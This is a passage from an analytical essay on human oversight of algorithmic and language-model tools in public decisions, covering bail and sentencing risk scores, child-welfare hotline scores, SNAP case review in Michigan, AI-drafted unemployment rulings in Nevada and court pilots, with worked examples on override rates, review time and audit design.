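Statewide studies cover many more cases, but without random assignment, other changes may explain the results. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) use evidence from Kentucky and Virginia to argue that a risk tool's effects depend heavily on how judges use it.

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), a study of more than a million cases, found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and gradually returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime rose along with releases.

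Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a later study also set in Kentucky, separates the prediction from the advice attached to it. Bail judges received a risk level in every case but an explicit recommendation in only some. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) explains that the recommendation changed decisions even when the prediction did not. A court that adopts a release matrix can therefore change its judges' decisions without giving them any new information about defendants.

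According to *Judging Risk*, Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines. The guidelines used scores to recommend alternatives to prison for the lowest-risk drug and property offenders, but judges could ignore this advice.

Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, according to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) and its earlier drafts. These changes offset each other. An HDSI (2021) summary of a lecture by Stevenson says that incarceration did not fall overall, although judges were explicitly told that the tool was meant to reduce it. The researchers also detected no gain in public safety, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

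Judges departed from the scores in consistent ways. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient treatment than the tool advised, while black defendants received longer sentences than it advised. Some of this leniency may be deliberate, because judges consider more than risk when sentencing. The racial difference is much harder to defend and could be a real-world case of selective adherence.

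Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges jailed the more dangerous people at each score, the simulation would underestimate the increase in reoffending.

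### Which overrides improve decisions?

An override helps if the judge has important information that the model doesn't use. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this with bail decisions in an American city, where judges often overrode the algorithm's recommendation.

When judges in the study overrode the algorithm, 90% did worse than it would have, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. To see what a random override would achieve, suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, 20 of whom would commit an offence or miss court. If a judge chose ten of the 100 by lottery and jailed them, about two would be among those 20. A judge with useful extra knowledge should identify more than two.

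The researchers collected further details from the case reports to find out what set the better judges apart. Both groups of judges used facts that the algorithm lacked, but the better judges chose more relevant ones. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor guide to misconduct before trial.

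The study included 62 judges, so 10% is only about six people. That is enough to show that some overrides can help, but not enough to say confidently what makes a judge good at them. The finding is also a reason not to measure oversight by the number of overrides, since judges who reject a third of the recommendations may be careful or merely erratic.

### Child protection workers in Allegheny County

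Researchers usually have to infer when a risk score was wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let them identify wrong scores directly. Staff on the county's child maltreatment hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the inputs, so the screen showed scores that differed from those the model should have produced.

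De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the correct ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The tool had changed how staff made decisions, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Staff had the caller's account and the family's records, and often seem to have recognized from these that the score did not fit.

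This is strong evidence that caseworkers can notice when a score is wrong because the software left out part of a family's history, since they can compare the score with that history. They have no similar way to notice that the model rates a whole group of families too highly because of biased training data, since each of those scores will agree with the records in front of them.

Some evidence suggests that staff can nevertheless reduce unequal treatment. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of the same hotline's decisions. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the investigation rates for black and white children, but the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw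 as the tool's limitations.

A smaller gap does not prove the decisions were more accurate, and the study's findings on accuracy were less clear. Human discretion appears to have reduced a racial disparity in this case but added to one in Virginia, so there is no general answer to whether overrides make a system fairer.

### What experiments add

In an experiment, researchers can choose the score and know the right answer, but usually the participants aren't real officials and their decisions have no real consequences.

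In laboratory experiments, people change few of their answers after seeing a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

Later writers have drawn different lessons from Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019). In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account, people who saw the algorithm's predictions made more accurate forecasts than people who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Both supporters and critics of risk scores can therefore cite the study. The predictions also lowered false positive rates for both black and white defendants, but their effects differed by race for high-risk defendants. Green and Chen found that participants could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's, which makes it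 difficult to know when to defer to the algorithm.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for automation bias and selective adherence by comparing advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert in any of them. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

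This pattern disappeared in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made Dutch officials unusually alert to discrimination. If so, the finding may not hold for officials elsewhere, or for the same officials ten years later. People may also behave more carefully when they know researchers are watching.

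*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether overseers can prevent discrimination. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Their own biases affected their choices even with the fair system. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

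This result concerns banks and employers rather than courts, but it is consistent with the limit of the Allegheny evidence. An overseer sees one case at a time, so if a system wrongly lowers women's scores by a few points, each decision can look reasonable. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of decisions.

### Why do judges resist scores while welfare staff approve them?

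Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges over-rely on risk tools, and that the tools have had modest effects at most. This seems hard to reconcile with the welfare failures, in which staff suspended thousands of payments or confirmed accusations that proved wrong.

The findings conflict partly because of how researchers and inquiries choose what to study. Inquiries examine welfare systems because something has gone badly wrong, whereas a court that volunteers for a trial is probably more careful than average. The review was not systematic, and most of its studies are American. It cites an analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%, which would cut a 40% incarceration rate to about 30%. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the trial's weaker result is more credible.

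The two kinds of evidence also measure different things. The trial compared decisions with and without a score, while welfare inquiries mostly count wrong decisions, some of which a caseworker might have made without any software. Still, a high approval rate can reveal rubber-stamping when the flags are often wrong. If only 12.5% of flags are right and staff confirm 80% of all flags, at least 67 of every 100 flagged people receive a wrong finding that staff approved.

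#### Time and independence

Lack of time may explain part of the difference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that workload affects how people respond to automated advice. But none of the field studies above varied the time available, so they cannot show how much it matters. More time also would not have helped HMRC's temporary staff much, because they could not judge the payroll records.

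Judges have more professional independence than caseworkers, and Virginia's judges could set the advice aside. But the hotline staff in Allegheny County also overrode scores, even when they had to ask a supervisor. Judges who seem to resist the software may be following someone else's advice instead. An older study cited in the review found that bail judges claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

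#### Who gets the blame?

There is better evidence that judges follow recommendations to avoid blame. When a released defendant commits a crime, people may hold the judge responsible. A lenient recommendation gives the judge some protection, since she can say she followed official advice. Albright argues that the Kentucky results are consistent with this explanation, because the recommendation changed decisions even though the prediction stayed the same. The results don't prove it, since judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted, or found it easier to accept.

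Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, provide a second test by studying bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. These judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. The political risk of releasing the wrong person changed over those few weeks, while the judges' training and legal powers stayed the same. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so the extra caution did little for public safety.

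Welfare staff probably often face a similar imbalance. If a caseworker pays a flagged claim that turns out to be fraudulent, the file will show that she ignored a warning. If she stops a flagged claim that was honest, she has followed the procedure, and the claimant may never appeal. Staff in that position have good reason to accept a flag even when they doubt it.

#### What the reviewer can see

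The cases differ most clearly in what the reviewer knew that the system did not. Dane County's judge had a police account and could hear from both lawyers. Allegheny's staff had the caller's account and the family's records. HMRC's temporary staff, working without the payroll check used in the pilot scheme, had almost no evidence that could show someone had returned when no return flight was recorded.

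HMRC also changed the staff, the forms and the search period, so this comparison is not a controlled experiment. But it explains why caseworkers in Pennsylvania could question a wrong score while those in Britain approved a wrong match, without assuming that either group was more diligent. Extra information doesn't guarantee a better decision. The weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study also knew more than the algorithm, and they used some of that information to jail people for having an address in another state.

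## What changes when a language model reads the file or drafts the decision?

The hotline staff in Allegheny County could catch a wrong score because they had the family's records in front of them. An official who works with a language model may instead read a summary or draft that the model made from the records, so she would be checking the model partly against its own output.

### A number and a paragraph

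Researchers can test a risk model by collecting the claims it scored at 20% and checking whether about 20% were fraudulent. A language model might instead write that an applicant's income "appears inconsistent" with her bank records. That phrase gives no probability to compare with the outcomes, so researchers cannot test it in the same way.

Language models calculate probabilities for the next piece of text, so a high probability for "denied" after "the claim is" may partly reflect how rulings usually end. An agency can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but would have to compare many such percentages with the correct answers before relying on them.

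The output can also vary because many systems choose each piece of text partly by chance. The same file may produce different wording on a second run, and occasionally a different recommendation. Running each file five times would expose some unstable recommendations, but five runs that agree may still share the same misreading.

### Copying, comparing and drafting

Suppose Rosa applies for food aid and uploads a payslip showing $620 for two weeks' work. The software has the least influence when it only copies that figure into the agency's form. If it enters $920 instead, a caseworker who compares the payslip with the form will see the mistake in seconds. According to Michigan Advance, Michigan's health and human services department uses optical character recognition for this, an older technology that turns images of text into data, and lets staff check the result.

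The software has more influence when it compares the file with the rules. It might copy $620 correctly but treat it as one week's pay, which would double Rosa's monthly income. The figure on the form matches the payslip, so the caseworker will find the error only if she repeats the calculation. A caseworker will look at a file that the software wrongly flags, but if it passes a file that contains a mistake, probably nobody will look until an audit or a complaint.

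The software has the most influence when it drafts the decision, because it selects the facts that matter and proposes an outcome. The draft might include the claim that Rosa concealed a second job, when she had reported it in a letter on page 40 of her file. An official can look up an invented statute or a false quotation. But nothing in the draft shows that a letter is missing, so the official has to know the file to notice.

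Some drafting is much safer because it doesn't concern an individual case. Indiana's workforce agency uses a tool built on Google's Gemini model to rewrite its standard unemployment documents in plainer language. Staff check every document before publication, and 58 revised documents are available, according to WOWO's *Indiana workforce agency uses AI to simplify government documents*. A mistake could mislead many claimants, but one careful check protects all of them, whereas every appeal ruling needs its own check.

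### Reading SNAP cases in Michigan

The Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) is the state's tool for finding mistakes in SNAP cases before approval. It uses AI alongside rules-based indicators, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The department told Michigan Advance that its case reader runs on Google's Vertex AI and that it does not use public-facing generative AI to process cases. Vertex AI supports both language models and other kinds of machine learning, so it is unclear from the platform alone how much of the reading a language model does.

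In March 2026 David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators that the tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months. Blake links those reviews to $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 a case. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) attributes the $150,000 to only about 1,500 of the reviews, or roughly $100 a case. Both accounts describe potential errors, so some of the payments may have been correct.

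Blake reports that state officials have not disclosed how often MiCARA wrongly flags a case. Without that rate, outsiders cannot tell whether caseworkers are mostly correcting mistakes or clearing files that were already right.

Michigan does publish a payment error rate for SNAP as a whole, which was 9.53% in fiscal year 2024 and 9.89% in 2025, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*. Both years ended before the three months Knezek described, so the increase is not evidence for or against MiCARA. A later fall would also be hard to attribute to the tool, because the state is spending $37.5 million to reduce errors.

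The department says that its eligibility staff make every decision, but it is less clear what they must read before deciding. The ACLU of Michigan requested the procedures for reviewing flags in a July 2026 letter, *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications*, and asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. A caseworker who sees only "income inconsistent" has to search the whole file. If the tool points to a payslip for $620 and an entry of $920, she can settle the question in a minute, but she may then look at nothing else.

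The group also asked for evidence on how well the tool handles applicants with limited English and files with unusual or incomplete documents. The error rate among these applicants could be high even if the average over all cases is low, and they may also find it hardest to explain a discrepancy.

Knezek told the senators that the tool could target the cases most likely to contain a payment error and those "most likely for fraud", which should be checked differently. The Michigan Department of Health and Human Services' *SNAP payment error rate* page lists the main causes of errors as wrong income calculations, late verification, incomplete documentation, misapplied policy and data entry. Many of these are mistakes by the office's own staff. A caseworker who reads a flag as a sign of fraud may question the applicant when she should be checking the office's calculations.

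### Other states' SNAP tools

News coverage often groups Michigan's tool with different kinds of systems. Nevada and West Virginia have bought a SAS product that assigns risk scores to potential errors so staff can start with the cases most likely to contain mistakes. Nevada spent about $1 million on it. SAS reports that the product helped caseworkers identify $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months, and the state says no one has wrongly lost benefits or waited longer because of it, according to Blake. West Virginia spent nearly $900,000 and expects its system to be fully operational by early 2027.

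Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine-learning software to find and correct SNAP errors. The state did not sign the contract until 11 September, so the software cannot have caused the rise in its average error rate from 14.49% through March to 14.61% through May. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) nevertheless cites that rise to suggest that the effort "appears to have had the opposite effect".

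Amanda Renteria, chief executive of the nonprofit Code for America, told Axios that a sharp drop in eligibility could signal a fault in an AI system. This is a useful warning sign, but enrollment can also fall for other reasons. The number of Floridians on SNAP fell by 22% in the year to July 2026, again before the contract. Renteria also recommends trying a system in a few small counties first, which would let a state compare them with counties that don't yet use it.

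### Unemployment appeals in Nevada

Nevada's employment agency uses a Google system to draft rulings in unemployment benefit appeals. The system compares the transcript of the Zoom hearing with relevant cases and with state and federal law, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). It then recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim, and at least one referee, the official who decides appeals, reviews the recommendation, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits*.

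State officials approved the contract with Google in August 2024, but disappointing accuracy delayed the tool's introduction until 2026. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law in tests on old appeals and failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, says both faults have been fixed, but that teaching the system to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought".

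Google's contract requires a 90% success rate, meaning that state workers consider nine out of ten decisions correct. If the tool only just met that standard, workers would think that 100 of every 1,000 drafts reached the wrong result.

Even a 90% score could be less impressive than it sounds, because if most of the old appeals had ended in refusal, a program that refused everyone would also score well. The agency could show this by reporting separate rates for the appeals claimants won and those they lost. It could also count drafts that reached the right result for a wrong reason, since a claimant who takes the case further has to challenge the reasons given.

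The tool would save time only on longer cases. It can produce a ruling in about five minutes, and review can add 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35 minutes. Without the tool, the work takes between ten minutes and several hours, so a three-hour case would become much quicker but a ten-minute case would become slower. The pandemic backlog that led Nevada to look for such a tool has also subsided.

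Mistakes that get through the review may be hard to undo. *Speed, Accuracy and Risk* (2024), an article about the Nevada project, cites the rule that a district court "cannot substitute its own judgment for the judgment of the appeal referee". If the referee signs a draft that does not account for a document, a judge may therefore have limited power to weigh the evidence again.

In March 2026 the agency expected to start using the tool within weeks, and a later opinion piece describes it as already in use. The Nevada Independent reports the success rate the contract requires, but no rate for live appeals.

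### Draft orders in court

In February 2026, Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing Learned Hand, a tool that drafts orders and research memos for judges. It combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to CalMatters, the Los Angeles contract is worth about $314,000, and Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement. The Riverside court's civil and probate attorneys use the tool mainly to draft memos that help judges reach decisions.

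The Los Angeles court says it tests the tool only on motions that judges have already decided, and that it is still months or years from using such a tool in practice. This is a sensible start because the court can compare a draft with the judge's ruling before anyone's case depends on the tool. But the comparison can't show how a judge would react to a draft she read before making up her mind.

The contract allows much more than the court says it is doing. It permits tests on live cases and covers criminal motions to exclude evidence from a trial and to seek relief after a conviction. Two supervising judges also told colleagues that the tool could help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence that they believe was based on racial bias. The court and the company deny any plans for this use, although the contract would permit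 it.

When CalMatters reported on the pilots, Learned Hand said that it tested for accuracy and bias but had not published any results. Its chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, argues that software has an advantage over human judges because it can be tested. Researchers can indeed give software the same motion a thousand times and change only the defendant's race, which they can't do with a judge in a real case. But defendants and their lawyers can't assess the tool from tests that only the company has seen.

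The two courts' policies require disclosure only when generative AI wrote the entire document. Under that wording, a judge who rewrote one paragraph of a generated order would apparently not have to disclose the use of AI.

CalMatters reports that the US Senate investigated federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey for issuing decisions that were drafted with generative AI and contained serious factual errors. These cases show that false statements can get past a judge's review, but not how often this happens.

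The researcher Damien Charlotin has documented nearly 90 cases in California since August 2024 in which litigants, lawyers or judges made mistakes while using AI. His count can't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many documents people wrote with AI in that time. It probably also undercounts subtler mistakes, because a misleading summary of a witness's evidence may pass unnoticed, while an opposing lawyer can quickly discover that a cited case does not exist.

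### Does the reviewer check the file or only the draft?

Public accounts of the Michigan, Nevada and California tools contain no measurements of what reviewers read before approving an output. Most comments about this are predictions. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator, warned The Nevada Independent, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." A Los Angeles judge told CalMatters that courts might "get stuck to that initial analysis".

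Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, goes further in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, arguing that referees will defer to the drafts because anyone who keeps rejecting them will slow down a process designed for speed. That is plausible, and the workload may add to the pressure, since approving a draft takes a signature while rejecting it may mean writing a new ruling. But Driscoll treats automation bias as nearly certain, and the field studies of risk scores don't support that. Dane County's judge, for example, rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail.

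However, that judge had a police account and heard from the lawyers. In Nevada, much depends on whether the referee who reviews a draft also held the hearing. If she did, she may remember a witness the draft leaves out. A colleague who was not there would have to find that witness in the transcript, and ten minutes is too short to read the transcript of an hour's hearing carefully.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and referees correct 70 of those without introducing errors into the others. The office would then issue 30 wrong rulings. That would be an improvement if referees working alone make 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, but worse if they make 20. To judge the tool, Nevada therefore needs to know how often its referees were wrong before they used it.

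*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), a study of caseworkers' notes, gives some idea of what people may still have to supply. The researchers worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was concerned about staying involved with some families for too long. Each family had a plan with goals, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The researchers asked a language model to find the case notes that concerned these goals, and labelled the same notes by hand to check its answers. They also used a second technique, which groups texts by topic, to compare the themes of the plans with those of the notes.

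The tools could help signal progress or a departure from the plan, but they failed to detect developments that required judgement based on social work training, which is where practitioners most wanted help. For example, it is easy to match a note that a father attended his anger management class with a goal, but deciding whether the children are now safe at home requires social work judgement.

The study did not test eligibility rules. Moon and colleagues used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model they could run locally to protect sensitive records, and newer models may do better. The result still shows the risk of testing a tool only on the parts of a file that are easiest to label.

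An agency could test its referees with closed cases. It could give one group the files alone and another group the files with drafts, some containing deliberate errors such as a wrong date, an inapplicable statute or the omission of a letter that is in the file. If referees caught the wrong statutes but missed the omitted letters, the agency would have good reason to think they were checking the drafts without reading the files.

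## What does effective human oversight need?

Most policies on government algorithms assume that the official who reviews a score or a draft can check it properly. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that, on the available evidence, people mostly cannot do the checking the policies ask of them. As a result, the policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems, because an agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person who signs off each decision.

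The person who reviews an AI system's output takes the blame for its errors. Suppose a caseworker approves a wrong flag and a family loses its benefit. She did not choose the model or set its threshold, and she may have had ten minutes to read the file, but she is held responsible for the decision. M. C. Elish (2019) calls somebody in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

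In its public record of the advances model, DWP describes the human decision as the "ultimate safeguard", but fair final decisions would not correct a disparity in whom the model refers. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal assessment in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and that DWP said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

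Green wants institutions to carry the burden instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the kind of decision involved and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. Under this rule, HMRC could not have used its pilot of the Child Benefit checks as evidence for the full scheme, because the full scheme dropped the payroll check.

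### Replies to Green

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that oversight can be effective, but only if the overseer meets four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning she can change what happens, and epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the case and the system. She also needs self-control, so she can act on her own judgment, and fitting intentions, meaning she wants to do the job properly. This is a definition rather than an experimental result, but an agency can check its own oversight against it.

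In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) agree with Green that agencies should first ask whether an algorithm suits the task. De Liban is the lawyer who sued Arkansas over its home-care algorithm. Both authors still want people to review individual benefit decisions, and write that human oversight improves outcomes. They cite Green's article for this, although it mainly argues the opposite. Allegheny County provides better evidence for their view, because hotline staff there were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

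Green's alternative also relies on people. A legislative committee may have no more time or technical knowledge than a caseworker, and it will probably depend on figures from the agency or the vendor. But it can look at thousands of results together.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Green would accept human oversight that an agency had tested. His rule makes most sense for systems that can stop a payment or keep someone in jail. For software that only decides who gets a reminder letter, the burden of requiring public approval before an agency may use it would probably outweigh the harm prevented.

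### What a reviewer needs

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) summarises work by the legal scholar Lena Enqvist, who points out that the results of oversight depend on who does it, at what stage, and under what mandate and working conditions. Job descriptions rarely settle these matters, so an agency needs records of what its reviewers can actually do.

Reviewers often have less authority to depart from an output than the official policy suggests. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of software that sets a patient's level of care. Staff might be free to choose any other level, or they might only be able to adjust the result by a fixed margin. A count of completed overrides will not reveal such a limit, so the agency also has to record overrides that a caseworker attempted but a supervisor or the software refused.

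A reviewer also needs information that the system did not produce, which HMRC's temporary staff lacked. An explanation from the model is a poor substitute for this information. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which people accepted a model's output more readily when it came with an explanation, whether or not the output was right. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend giving staff the claimant's original data as well as the system's interpretation of it. If the case software logs which documents staff open, managers can count the decisions staff made without opening any.

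The average time per case can look adequate even when some cases get too little. A caseworker who spends 55 minutes on one difficult file and a minute on each of five others averages ten minutes a case. The agency therefore needs to know the time spent on each file and each caseworker's daily caseload. The recorded time may still overstate the time spent reviewing, because a file can be open on the screen while the caseworker answers the phone.

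Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that nobody yet knows what training works best. They suggest teaching staff about the system's known faults and its performance for different groups, then adjusting the course according to what helps. For the invented fraud model, the most useful lesson might be that seven out of eight flagged claimants are honest. Each person's results on old cases with known answers, before and after the course, would be a much better measure of whether the training worked than a certificate of attendance.

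Finally, overriding a flag should be no harder or riskier for the reviewer than upholding it. If a caseworker can uphold a flag with one click but must spend ten minutes explaining why she cleared it, clearing 12 flags in a day adds two hours of work that a less careful colleague avoids. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove most of this difference. To find hidden penalties for overriding, an agency can check whether its performance reviews count wrong refusals as well as wrong payments, and whether staff who often override get worse ratings for similar work.

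*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that people could be more motivated to oversee AI well if they find the job satisfying. It concedes that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions or a conflict of interest.

### How many errors survive a review

Good reviews take a lot of staff time. If an official spends 1,600 hours a year on files, reviewing the 11,200 flags in the earlier fraud example for ten minutes each would take about 1,870 hours, a little more than one official's working year. Spending two hours on each, which might leave time to call an employer, would take 22,400 hours, or a year's work for 14 officials.

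Even good reviewers leave many mistakes. Suppose they clear 90% of the 9,800 wrong flags and mistakenly clear 10% of the 1,400 right ones. They then uphold 980 wrong flags and 1,260 right ones, so 44% of the 2,240 remaining cases are still wrong. The table shows how this share changes if the reviewers are better or worse at recognising wrong flags:

| Share of wrong flags that reviewers clear | Wrong flags upheld | Right flags upheld | Share of upheld flags that are wrong |
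|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,900 | 1,260 | 80% |
| 90% | 980 | 1,260 | 44% |
| 99% | 98 | 1,260 | 7% |

Even when reviewers catch nine in ten of the wrong flags, nearly half of the people they find against are honest, because so many of the flags were wrong to begin with. To bring that share below 5%, reviewers would have to catch about 99.3% of the wrong flags.

An agency with only 1,870 hours for review could give about 930 cases two hours each. It would have to choose the cases with the highest scores and pay the other eleven-twelfths without a review. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban similarly suggest that agencies consider deciding in the claimant's favour when they cannot provide oversight in time. They also warn that the cost of oversight will probably offset some of the savings agencies hope to get from AI.

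### Why an override rate proves little

A high override rate does not show that reviewers can tell wrong flags from correct ones. The reviewers who clear 90% of the wrong flags override the model in 8,960 of 11,200 cases, or 80%. If they instead cleared 80% of all flags at random, their override rate would be the same, but 1,960 of the 2,240 flags they upheld would be wrong, or 87.5% instead of 44%.

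A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If 95% of a model's flags are right, perfect reviewers will override 5% of them. With the invented fraud model, however, a 5% override rate would mean reviewers had upheld at least 9,240 wrong flags. Managers therefore cannot interpret the rate until they know from a source other than the reviewers how often the flags are right.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise senior staff to investigate if the number of overrides suddenly drops. The developer may have corrected a fault, or a new deadline may have stopped people from reading the files.

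Appeals do not provide a reliable error rate either. Suppose 100 of the 2,240 people appeal and 80 of them win. The agency could truthfully report that fewer than 4% of its decisions were overturned, while a critic could point out that 80% of appeals succeeded. Neither figure is close to the real error rate of 44%, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. A rise in successful appeals is still a good reason to look for a fault.

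### Designing the review

DWP mixes unmarked control cases into the queue of flagged advances, so an official cannot tell which cases the model flagged and cannot treat a flag as evidence. She may still suspect every case because it is in her queue, so the design should work better if control cases make up a large share of the queue.

DWP also measures the model against these control cases, but wrong refusals count as fraud in both groups and distort the comparison. Suppose 12.5% of the model's referrals and 2% of the control cases are fraudulent, which makes the model about six times as good as random selection. If officials catch all the fraud but also wrongly refuse 5% of honest requests, they will refuse 16.9% of the referrals and 6.9% of the control cases, and the model will seem only 2.4 times as good as random selection. DWP could have a second official decide some of the same requests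 without seeing the first decision. If the two officials disagreed, at least one of them would be wrong.

Hiding the model from officials also prevents them from reporting its faults, because they do not know they are working with it. DWP's record lists the required training as "N/A". The record does not compare officials who see the risk rating with officials who don't, so the benefit of hiding the rating is plausible but unmeasured.

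#### Judging first

Where staff do see a score, they could write down their own view before seeing it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues, in which participants judged defendants with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed participants' decisions more when they saw it before making their own judgment. The study was a simulation, so it is weaker evidence about how judges decide real cases.

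The design records a caseworker's estimates before and after she sees the score, so managers can measure the score's influence directly. But it takes longer, because she has to read the whole file before the software can help her. Busy staff might also enter a token estimate to reach the next screen. Green considers this design too, but thinks such improvements can help only to a limited extent.

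#### Referring uncertain cases to people

An agency could let the model advise on clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to people. Sargeant and colleagues measure doubt by entropy, which for a predicted probability p is:

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model gives a probability of 0% or 100%, and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. If the agency sets the limit at 0.9, the system treats every probability between about 32% and 68% as uncertain. It can then withhold the prediction, so that the official decides alone, or show it with a yellow warning.

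Withholding the model's output in uncertain cases helps only if officials judge those cases better than the model does, which is more likely when they are checking a disputed income than when they are predicting future offending. Models also tend to be less certain about groups with little past data, so withholding outputs could unfairly leave more people from those groups waiting for a slower and less consistent human decision. For legal reasons, Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the output with a warning, but they are unsure whether this leads to better decisions.

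Entropy also doesn't measure some important kinds of uncertainty. A score of 0.32 has the same entropy whether it is based on 84 past claims or 84,000. If the model gives a new type of fraud a 5% score, the system will not mark the case as uncertain.

#### Automatic approvals and random audits

A simpler division of work is to automate approvals and require a person for every refusal, as automatic Medicaid renewal does. In the fraud example, the agency would pay the 88,800 unflagged claims at once, including 600 fraudulent ones, and staff would examine the rest. The reason for this division is that a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval, not that a trial has shown it works. It protects claimants only if staff do more than confirm the refusals the software suggests.

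An agency can measure the quality of its reviews by auditing a random sample of finished cases. An experienced official decides each case again from the original documents, without seeing the score or the first decision. Auditing 100 of the 2,240 upheld flags would take 200 hours at two hours each. The estimated error rate would usually fall within ten percentage points of the true 44%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem.

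Finding missed fraud takes a much larger sample. Only about 0.7% of the unflagged claims are fraudulent, so a sample of 100 would contain none about half the time. The audit still has to include these claims, because reviewers never see them.

### Oversight of the whole system

People who handle one case at a time cannot fix every fault. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe software that regularly sets too little home care for people with cerebral palsy. Front-line staff might correct the cases they notice, but the software would make the same error for the next patient. An official with authority over the software can have it corrected once for everyone.

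That official should test the staff and the software together before launch, with the same forms, time limits and level of experience as the real process. Amsterdam's live pilot revealed problems that tests on past applications had not. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend monitoring running systems with dashboards that would show, for example, a sudden jump in one type of notice. They also want agencies to have technical advice that does not come from the vendor.

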